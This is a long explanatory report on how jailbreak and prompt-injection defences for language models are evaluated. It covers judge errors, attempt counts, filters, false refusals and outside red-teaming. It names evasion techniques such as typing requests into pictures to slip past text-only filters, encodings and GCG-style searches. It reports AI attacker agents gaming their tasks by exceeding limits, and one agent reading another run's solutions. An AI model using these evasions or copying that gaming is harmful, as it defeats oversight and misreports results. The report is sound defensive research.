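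The Best-of-N attack sends a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters and succeeds if the judge flags any of the answers. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. The audit also casts doubt on gains from longer optimisation, because people did not consistently rate the answers as more harmful as the attacks progressed.

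Multiplying by precision is the right correction for a tester who stops at the first flagged answer, but it is harsh on an attack that has produced many. With precision q and K flagged answers to one request, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − (1 − q)^K, provided the judge's errors are independent. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) averages this over all B requests:

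corrected success rate = (1/B) · Σ [ 1 − (1 − q)^K ]

If a judge's precision is 20%, one flagged answer has a 20% chance of being a real success, and ten have an 89% chance of including at least one. But ten near-identical answers may all have fooled the judge for the same reason, in which case this formula greatly overestimates the chance. It also doesn't account for successes that the judge missed. Using several judges doesn't replace a human check, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

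### An attacker that learned the score

Many automated attacks use a score to decide what to try next, so they can end up exploiting flaws in the score. Nasr and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to make a model defended by StruQ print a set phrase. The score measured the probability the model assigned to that phrase. Their attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it, and it learned to raise the score by repeating one string many times. Language models have a well-known tendency to continue repetitions, so the higher score was not evidence that the defence had failed.

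Researchers call this reward hacking. Here it would have made the defence look weaker than it was, so an outside team hoping to report a break has as much reason to distrust its own score as an author hoping to report a success. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for reward hacking.

The hand check matters particularly for the 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, because the score guiding that attack included the HarmBench classifier's verdict. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges raised more false alarms on models with Circuit Breakers than on ordinary ones. Without the hand check, it would be hard to know how much of the 100% came from breaking the defence and how much from fooling the classifier.

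### How many attempts?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Two papers could test the same attack on the same defence and correctly report success rates of 1%, for one attempt, and 63%, for a hundred. Beyer and colleagues found that the literature mixes these measures. Some attacks refine one prompt, which is then tested once. In others, the judge scores every candidate prompt along the way, and the attack counts as a success if any of them works.

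The formula does not reliably convert one figure into the other, because attempts are seldom independent. Suppose one request in a hundred always gets past the defence and the other 99 never do. The success rate is then 1% whether each request is tried once or a hundred times. A single-attempt rate of 1% can therefore correspond to a hundred-attempt rate anywhere from 1% to 63%, so evaluators have to measure the hundred-attempt rate directly.

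False alarms accumulate over attempts as well. If a judge wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, the measured success rate against an unbreakable defence is 10% after one attempt and 65% after ten. Beyer and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check the results of many-attempt attacks by hand wherever possible.

How a model picks its words also affects an attack's score. Most tests have the model choose the most probable token at each step, so it always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Commercial chatbots usually pick with some randomness, so a prompt that fails in the test may work for a user who sends it several times.

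### Filter or model?

Many products put a filter in front of a model that already refuses harmful requests. If an attack on the combination fails, the result is counted as the filter's success, although the model might have refused anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately. Whenever their filter blocked a prompt, it replaced the model's answer with a fixed sentence. They could therefore count the blocks by searching for that sentence, and use a judge to count the model's refusals among the remaining answers.

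WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, was tested in front of two models that accept both text and pictures, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. The attacks disguised harmful requests as code to complete or as formal logic. The table gives the results per 100 prompts.

| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the attack in a picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
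| The disguised attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can produce the first result by typing the request into a picture. In a separate test with undisguised requests, WildGuard blocked all 100 when they were sent as text and none when they were sent as pictures. The pictures never reached WildGuard, so it blocked no harmless ones either. Counting all the requests stopped by either the filter or the model can hide this failure. When the requests were in pictures, a text-only filter blocked none of the 100, but InternVL3-8B, the model behind it, refused 91. With a filter that can read pictures, the total stopped was 100, of which the filter blocked 99.

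The third result cannot happen in a real product, because a filter that could recover the plain request from the disguised one would not need the test. It comes from a mistake that is easy to make in the evaluator's software. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that a widely used collection of attacks stores the plain request next to the disguised version, without marking which one the defence should receive. In their own measurements, one defence cut the attack success rate by 63 points when it was given the plain request and by an insignificant 3 points when it was not. They know of no other published result affected by this mistake.

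A share of refusals is not a measure of harm prevented, as the paper itself stresses. For that, the tester has to run the same attacks with no filter at all:

| Model and disguise | Attack success, no filter | Filter reads the attack as sent | Filter reads the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| InternVL3-8B, logic | 39% | 25% | 1% |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 60% | 44% | 1% |
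| Pixtral-12B, logic | 51% | 31% | 1% |

In the first row, the filter blocked 28 prompts but the success rate fell by only 9 points, so about 19 of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. In the last row, it blocked 30 and the rate fell by 20 points, so most of the blocked attacks would otherwise have succeeded. These are rough estimates, because the models' answers vary between runs and each row covers 100 prompts. Still, the filter did help under realistic conditions, but by far less than the last column suggests.

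### False refusals

A defence that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Of the set-ups that Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested on Google's Gemini models, the one with the best safety figures also refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

Beyer and colleagues therefore want every defence paper to report false refusals, meaning harmless requests that the defence blocks, next to the attack success rate. Few papers do this, and many check only that the defended model still does well on general tests of ability, which contain few requests that look dangerous. A better test uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. This test also takes little compute, since the model answers each question once and no attack is needed.

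The choice of harmless requests can matter as much as the choice of attacks. In the text tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 13% of ordinary harmless requests and 78% of harmless requests picked to look suspicious. A company whose customers ask about household chemicals would want to know the second figure. Some collections also include requests that are not clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an email resembling a phishing attempt to learn the warning signs. Some developers might reasonably want their models to refuse that request.

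### Small test sets

The comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also covered 250 harmless requests, of which o1 wrongly refused 18 and Claude 28. If the two models were equally good, a difference of this size would still arise by chance about 12% of the time. Beyer and colleagues accept the original conclusion that o1 was better on both counts, but only because larger private test sets supported it.

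Published tests of attacks are often smaller still. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 harmful requests, often with no explanation of how the requests were chosen. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and few papers report such an interval. The interval matters most for the results that sound best for a defence. By the same method, no successes in 40 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.8%, and no successes in 100 with up to 3.6%. These intervals account only for chance in the selection of requests, not for a weak attack or a faulty judge.

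Small differences in software can matter more than sampling error. Llama 2 begins its answers with an invisible space token. In Beyer and colleagues' test, GCG had a 91% success rate when the tester's code included this token and 63% when it didn't. Someone who left the token out while testing a new defence could easily have credited the defence with the 28-point drop. Against Llama 3.1, several reasonable ways of setting up the same attack gave success rates between 71% and 85%.

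Small test sets have an advantage, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. GCG needs so many queries for each request that a rule demanding thousands of requests would exclude most university groups. Fifty requests are also plenty when the effect is large. Attack success against some defences rose from near zero to over 90% in the re-test by Nasr and colleagues, a change too large for sampling error to explain. But fifty requests are too few to show that one defence beats another by five points.

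### Counting the attacker's effort

If one model writes a defamatory article on the first try and another only on the tenth, the attack success rate over ten tries is 100% for both. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that evaluators should also report how much effort an attack takes, as cryptographers do when they estimate the work needed to break a cipher.

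They measure the computation an attack uses in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing gradients takes about another 4NL. For each number of queries from one to ten, they plot the share of attacks that have succeeded against the average computation spent so far. They use this curve to find the computation at which half the attacks have succeeded. A second measure, average efficiency, is how much success the attacker gains per unit of computation, which helps to compare attacks that never reach the halfway mark.

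The table shows some of their HarmBench results, measured in trillions of operations. JailBroken is a simple attack that tries ready-made ways of disguising a request, such as role-play.

| Model | Attack | Success within ten queries | Computation to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | JailBroken | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | GCG | 100% | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | JailBroken | 99% | 8.2 |
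| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | JailBroken | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | GCG | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | 36% | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | GCG | 67% | 189.0 |

The first two rows have the same success rate, but GCG needed more than six times as much computation. In the last two, extra safety training made a model easier to break with GCG, although it reduced the success of PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, from 98% to 75%. For the model with extra training, the computation JailBroken needed was about five times higher for harassment, the highest of the kinds of harm, than for cybercrime, the lowest, and a single overall figure would hide that difference.

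Ehghaghi and colleagues read the Qwen2.5 rows as evidence that larger models resist GCG better. The fall in attack success from 99% to 73% supports this reading, but the twentyfold rise in computation is weaker evidence than it seems. A model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation to run, so most of the rise would have occurred even if the larger model had been just as easy to attack. Computation is also a poor measure of what some attackers spend. Someone who attacks a commercial product pays per query, and a skilled person can spend an afternoon on an attack that uses very little computation.

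"Not reached" means not reached within ten queries, which is very few for GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not adapt their attacks to the defences, and they relied on a single automated judge. Its false alarms would distort both the success rate and the number of queries an attack appears to need. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of failed attacks as successes, independently each time, the measured success rate against a model that never gave a harmful answer would pass 50% on the seventh query.

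## What makes an adversarial evaluation fair?

An adversarial evaluation is fair if a weak defence would fail it and a defence that does what its authors claim would pass. Attackers can make it unfair by being careless, which can let a weak defence pass, or by ignoring the stated rules, which can cause a sound defence to fail. Defenders can make it unfair by making a claim too vague to refute or by changing the defence partway through. The 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues, written with image classifiers in mind, sets out most of what each side should do.

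### What the defender owes

The defender has to state a testable threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence intended to withstand changes with an L2 norm of at most 1.5 (the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). An attacker could refute this claim by finding a change within that limit that defeats the defence, whereas "our method improves robustness" is too vague to refute. The threat model may limit what the attacker can see and change, but it should not dictate the method of attack.

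The defender also has to stop changing the defence before the attacker starts, or nobody will know which version the result describes. This is a particular problem with commercial models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that companies often update their models unannounced. If a jailbreak worked in March and fails in May, an outsider can't tell whether the company trained a better model or just blocked that one prompt.

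Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release their code and the same trained model they tested, with a script that runs the whole defence on one input. Compliance seems poor. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 211 papers that proposed image defences and had public code. They tried to run each defence, giving up on most after a few hours, and got those from 46 papers to work. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. The other 165 papers may well be correct, but an outsider could not have checked them in a few hours.

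Finally, the defender has to report how much the defence disrupts ordinary use. A defence that rejects suspicious inputs has a threshold, and a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless inputs. The guidance therefore recommends a curve that shows both rates at every threshold. How much disruption is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless email, it will block about 100 harmless messages for every injection that arrives. A bank might accept that, but a newspaper that relies on tips from strangers probably would not.

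### What the attacker owes

The attacker has to stay within the threat model. This is easy to get wrong, as the error in the first attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" showed, so a separate program should check every successful input against the stated limits.

The attacker also has to show that the attack works on something, because until it does, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that would fail against any model. They recommend trying a new attack on defences already known to be broken, or on a deliberately weakened model.

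Evaluators also need to check successful attacks, by hand where a judge scored them. The report should then give the number of steps or queries and the other settings, and explain how the attacker chose them, so that readers can repeat the attack and see how far the attacker adapted it. The guidance recommends a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks over a long one full of near-copies.

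An attacker who compares several defences should put the same effort into attacking each one. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, gave two of its attacks up to 200 runs per task to beat that defence, but tested rival defences with attacks that had not been adapted to them. The paper acknowledges this and warns that the rivals may be more vulnerable than they look. *APEX* (2026), another paper on agent defences, made a better comparison by building separate attacks for each defence and using each attack only against the defence it was built for.

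Publishing an attack in full is harder to justify for jailbreaks than for pixel attacks, because other people could use the jailbreaks. In a post that UK AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute argues for being as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding sensitive details such as jailbreak techniques. Readers then have to trust the tester's claim that the attack worked, unless the tester lets a third party repeat it.

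### The 2019 checks

Most of the checks in the guidance test the attack, because a low success rate means little if the attack was faulty. They flag results that a working attack could not produce. For example, every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows. If the measured accuracy does rise, the attack has missed some changes that would fool the model.

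| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem | Use with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow larger changes | Accuracy stops falling | The attack gets stuck | No agreed measure of size |
| Allow unlimited changes | Some inputs survive | The attack is faulty | Mainly for embedding attacks |
| Double the number of steps | More attacks succeed | The attack stopped too early | Yes, by doubling queries or attempts |
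| Try random guesses or attacks without gradients | They succeed where gradients failed | Gradient masking | Little, since gradient attacks on text are weak |
| Fix the defence's random numbers | The attack still fails | Randomness was not what stopped it | Yes |
| Remove the defence | The attack still fails | The attack, or some other component, is at fault | Yes |
| Test with an attack not used in training | It does much better | The defence overfits | Yes |

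Suppose that testers attack a classifier with ten equally common labels, raising the limit on each pixel value in stages:

| Permitted change (out of 255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 71% | 58% | 55% | 54% | 54% |

A paper that tested pixel changes only up to a limit of 8 would report a respectable 58% accuracy. At a limit of 128, however, the attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so accuracy should be no higher than 10%. The attack reduces it only to 54%, at least 44 points too high, so there is little reason to trust the attack's result at 8.

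Doubling the number of steps shows whether an attack's search has finished. At the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks to level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. Attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 queries.

They describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. Adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not satisfy every item, and they expected some useless defences to satisfy them all. The checks catch mistakes that testers have made before but may miss new ones.

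### What changes with language models

Rando and colleagues argue that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned to language models. One example is the limit on how much an attacker may change the input. In image tests, researchers had to keep the altered picture nearly the same as the original, because replacing a cat with a dog makes "dog" the correct label. Instructions for making a nerve agent are forbidden whatever the user typed, so there is no natural limit on changes to the prompt, and nobody can draw the curve above for a chatbot.

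Unlimited attacks are also less informative. A user can supply a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. The nearest equivalent to the image check is the unlimited embedding attack that Schwinn and Geisler used to test Circuit Breakers.

Testers also learn less from comparing attacks with and without gradients, because gradient searches on text are close to random search, according to Rando and colleagues.

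Output filters can create a scoring problem that did not arise in image tests. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, the filter removes the answers that the judge would have flagged. The defence can then score almost perfectly even if it lets through other harmful answers, because the judge misses them too.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that researchers have only moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always going to be messier. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model can refuse to give bomb-making instructions in any context. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. A third objection is that newer models resist attacks better. They respond that the average attack may have become harder while the worst case has barely improved.

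Rando and colleagues' argument is more convincing for defences that survive testing than for those that fail. Evaluators can still show that a language-model defence is weak, as Nasr and colleagues did for twelve defences, but they no longer have a good way to tell whether an attack failed because the defence was strong. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend smaller, formally defined problems, like the earlier work on small pixel changes. One example would be a jailbreak limited to a fixed number of added words.

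### How much should the attacker know and spend?

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, because a competent white-box test also covers attackers who know less. Carlini and Wagner included an unaware attacker in their 2017 paper to show that some detectors failed even against it. They later regretted not making that purpose clear, and asked researchers not to cite the paper to justify such tests.

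Companies can reasonably object to tests that give attackers the model's parameters, since their customers don't have them. Rando and colleagues accept that complex, partly secret systems have protected users, but add that secrecy prevents rigorous testing. A sensible compromise is to assume the attacker has full knowledge when the claim is about a method, and to allow secrets when it is about a product, as long as the company lists what it keeps secret and tests again if any of it leaks.

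Giving an attacker information does not always help it. Access to the MELON paper and code helped Nasr and colleagues' search attack find a better strategy. But the AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench* did no better, and sometimes did worse, when they could read the paper describing a defence, because they got stuck on the defence's code before the description became useful.

There is a similar dispute over how much computing power to allow the attacker. Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, and can think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Recent tests on agents have allowed far fewer tries. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows ten rounds of refinement, and one of the attacks in *APEX* tries up to four candidates. These limits are probably low because each try means running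 an agent through a task.

Such budgets can easily be too small. When Nasr and colleagues broke Gemini defended by Spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 queries, so a limit of four would have missed at least half of those successes. The attackers and tasks were different, so we can't infer from this how much the newer tests missed. A plot of successes against queries would help, because if the curve is still climbing when the budget runs out, the budget determined the result.

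The right budget for a red team depends on the claim it is testing. A company that claims only that its product withstands $1,000 of effort should also explain why real attackers would not spend more.

### Patches and higher costs

A company that learns of a jailbreak usually patches its product. Anthropic aims for safeguards that make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its safeguards report includes an assessment of how well the company responds to new jailbreaks. If the claim covers the whole process of finding and fixing vulnerabilities, one jailbreak does not refute it.

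But a patch creates a different defence, which needs its own adaptive test because the old results don't apply to it. The claim about the original defence remains refuted. RTV, the replacement for JBShield, did well against attacks made to beat JBShield, but some attacks made to beat RTV itself got through. Similarly, a software repair can stop the original exploit and fail against the next one, so *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tests repaired programs with further attacks.

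A claim about rapid patching can be tested as well. If attackers need D days on average to find a new jailbreak after each patch, and the company needs R days to notice and close it, the product is open to attack for a share of the time equal to

R / (D + R)

With D = 30 and R = 3, that is about 9%. Attackers who keep a jailbreak secret make R longer, and the company may not know by how much.

A defence that only increases the resources needed for an attack has failed if its developers claimed that nobody could break it, but it may have succeeded if they claimed that it would deter casual attackers. Even modest standards can expose weak products. The *AI Security Leaderboard* defines a minimal standard, under which developers should provide reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a set of readily accessible jailbreaks, and several leading models did not meet it in August 2026.

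Attack costs can fall quickly. If finding a reusable jailbreak costs $10,000 and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $10 per person. Anyone who reports the cost of an attack should therefore state whether attackers can share what they find, and should update the estimate regularly as tools improve.

### Who should attack?

Authors should attack their own defence first, since they know it best and can fix it easily. Carlini and colleagues tell them to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that the defence is ineffective, which is difficult for people who have just spent a year building it. Rivals have an incentive to show that the defence fails, and may be tempted to stretch the threat model or to report only the defences they broke.

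Experts paid by a developer can examine systems that its rivals can't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member AI companies, says outside assessors can help confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise the developer lacks. SecureBio asks developers for a version of a model close to the one they will release and another without safety filters or safety training. The second shows what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. The drawback is that the developer controls the experts' access and pay.

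No single group of attackers is enough to test a defence, but their results are easy to combine because an input counts as broken if any of them breaks it. AI agents have recently joined these groups, and they could make adaptive attacks much less work.

### AI agents as attackers

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues thought that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* tested this five years later. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered copies within the usual limits on how much a picture may change. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered copies is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

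The agents worked in four stages: getting the defence to run on a picture, making its gradients usable, trying a one-step attack and extending it to many steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research implementations, for a final success rate of about 21%. It broke 13 of the 24 simplified implementations. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified implementations (75%), but only 6 of the research ones according to the text and detailed results (a figure caption gives 9).

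Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. But the agents also never found the right remedy when a defence had misleading gradients, which was the hard part of the 2018 re-test. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so even a low success rate could have been worth paying for.

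Those were models from early 2025. *Claudini* (2026) gave newer agents a different task, inventing attack algorithms that work on many inputs. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published attacks and their results. In each of about 100 rounds, it proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, tested it under a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan the next version.

The researchers first had the agent attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its attacks on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published attack got 48% of these past the filter. The agent's best attacks from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it.

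In another experiment, the agent developed attack algorithms by trying to make three unrelated models produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms against MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The best algorithm made the model print a set word in all 50 tests, while the best published attack succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. Printing one word is an easier goal than getting an agent to misuse an email account, but the attack had not been developed for this model or for prompt injection.

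The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. They also cheated, so AI attackers evidently need the same checks as human ones. After running out of real improvements, Claude began lengthening the attack text beyond the permitted limit and trying random starting points until one scored well. This improved its score on the training request but not on the test requests. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked at the solutions from a Claude run on the same machines and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped it and rolled it back to an earlier point.

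*Claudini* argues that surviving attacks of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defence. This seems right for defences that researchers can run themselves, since the code is public and failure clearly refutes a defence. But the agents needed white-box access and searched only for strings of tokens, so they would not have discovered that a text filter can't read pictures or that an injection can be disguised as company policy. Like AutoAttack, this kind of search is best treated as only a minimum test.

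Ordinary defence papers already include attacks written by AI agents. *APEX*, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write attacks against each defence with feedback from earlier tries, then froze the attacks before the final test.

### GovAI's recommendations for biology

Safeguards against biological misuse raise most of these issues at once, and developers have no agreed way to judge such safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, makes seven recommendations under four principles.

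The first principle is that results should be comparable across companies. Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the share of harmless requests their safeguards block. They should also report in a standard form how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark suited to the first kind of reporting. It scores models on refusing hazardous biology requests and on answering safe ones.

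The second principle is that developers should assess each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The third is that developers should specify how much stronger the safeguards must become as a model gives more help with biology, and how they will reassess them after new findings. The fourth protects legitimate science by giving vetted researchers special access, with extra oversight if developers relax the model's restrictions for them.

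Shared benchmarks are useful for comparing refusals and false refusals, but because they are static, the evidence on robustness has to come from adaptive attacks. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations concentrate on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine all three into overall "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker, but does not present this as a finished standard.

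### A protocol for an invented filter

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads email, with a filter to block prompt injections. The company claims that an outsider can make the assistant take an unrequested action for at most 5% of malicious goals. A fair test could run as follows.

1. The company writes down the threat model. The attacker can send text emails of up to 2,000 words, knows how the filter works but cannot see its scores, and may try 500 emails per goal on a test account.
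2. The company freezes the assistant and the filter, gives both a version number, and lets the testers run copies.
3. The testers choose 200 goals, such as forwarding an invoice to a stranger, and keep them secret from the company. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in 200 are compatible with a true rate of up to 4.3%, and four with slightly more than 5%. The claim therefore passes only if attackers achieve three goals or fewer.
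4. The testers attack the assistant with the filter off, then with a deliberately broken filter that ignores subject lines. If the attacks fail here, the testers repair them before going on.
5. The company's engineers, two outside experts with 40 hours each, and an AI agent attack the real filter. A goal counts as achieved if any of them achieves it.
6. An attack succeeds if the assistant's log shows the action before the filter's first alarm, a rule borrowed from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. A person checks every success and 50 of the failures.
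7. The testers double the budget on 40 goals that nobody achieved. Any new successes fall outside the claim, but the report mentions them.
8. The testers run 10,000 harmless emails through the filter, including 1,000 that look suspicious, such as a real request from the IT department to delete a file. They report the share blocked in each group.

Suppose the attackers achieve 164 of 200 goals with the filter off and 31 with it on. The filter also blocks 0.6% of the ordinary emails and 9% of the suspicious-looking ones. The 5% claim is wrong, because the measured rate is 15.5%. The company can still say that its filter reduced successful attacks from 82% to 15.5% for attackers with 500 tries, as long as it publishes the blocking rates too. If it then patches the filter, it should use the 31 successful attacks to check the repair, and the testers should attack the new version with 200 new goals.

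## How do outside teams test the safeguards of commercial models, and what have they found?

A commercial AI product usually combines several defences, and an outside team has to get past all of them, often without knowing what they are. Outside teams still break most of the products they attack. Some products take specialists many hours to break, but automated combinations of techniques from public forums are enough to break others.

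Suppose a user asks for help making a nerve agent. An input filter may block the request before the main model writes anything. If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse, as its developer trained it to do. A monitor can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, or look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. An output filter then checks the answer. The company can also track the account's activity over days or weeks and suspend it. These layers protect only hosted products because, as Davies points out, attackers who can change a model's parameters can remove any guardrail.

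### What outsiders can reach

A team using an ordinary paid account faces the same layers of safeguards as a real attacker and can start at once, but it may be breaking the service's rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers, and that the protection companies offer to people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. A confidentiality agreement can also stop researchers who report a jailbreak privately from publishing it.

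Government institutes and contractors often get more access, such as to a model before its release or to a copy without safeguards. AISI, the UK institute where Davies works, describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. Early access gives the developer time to fix the problems testers find.

Account monitoring is the hardest safeguard to test from outside. A company is unlikely to suspend testers it has invited, and a tester who loses an account risks much less than a criminal whom the company reports to the police.

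### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Some of the most widely reported government tests do not examine safeguards. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

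AISI measured the models' capabilities with their safeguards disabled, so these figures don't show what a customer could get the models to do. They also don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company, because the network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Capability tests measure how much harm a jailbreak might allow, while safeguard tests measure how hard it is to find one. A model can do badly on one and well on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not solve Zero Energy, was one of two models that withstood every attack in the largest public comparison of safeguards in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Sol's more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, as the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company strengthened the safeguards accordingly.

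### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI's safeguard testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks and record how long the search takes. By the time Davies gave a talk in 2025, he and his team had worked with most of the leading developers for two years and had jailbroken every leading model they tested. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others' took about five hours.

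AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, especially since the testers had presumably improved in the meantime. However, the comparison covers only two models and one team, so it is poor evidence of a general trend. Search times also vary with luck, and a different team might have been several times faster or slower.

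In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The accompanying paper by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reports success against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. The program's only feedback from each query was whether the filter had flagged it. If a program can search for jailbreaks, the hours experts spend finding one are no longer a good measure of how well a product resists attack. But the search triggers many flags before it succeeds, so a company that monitors whole accounts has a chance to notice it.

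### Anthropic's two trials

Constitutional Classifiers are input and output filters that Anthropic trains on artificial examples it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic twice paid outsiders to attack them, with different results.

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System | Early prototype | Later version that blocked far fewer harmless requests |
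| Length | About two months | One week in February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | 1 |

In the private trial, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would make the model answer all ten questions, and nobody claimed it. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic then built a lighter version of the filters and tested it on 10,000 artificial attacks. It reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In the public challenge, four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

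It is tempting to conclude that the later version was weaker, or that a larger crowd made the difference. Either may be true, but the results don't require it. If participants find a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is

e^(−3000/3700) ≈ 44%

So the same defence could easily have produced both outcomes. The private result showed that those participants found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of effort, which is far from showing that nobody could find one.

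Anthropic still learned from the public challenge which kinds of attack worked, including encodings and harmless-looking substitutes for suspicious words. It deployed the classifiers with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025.

### Gray Swan's arena

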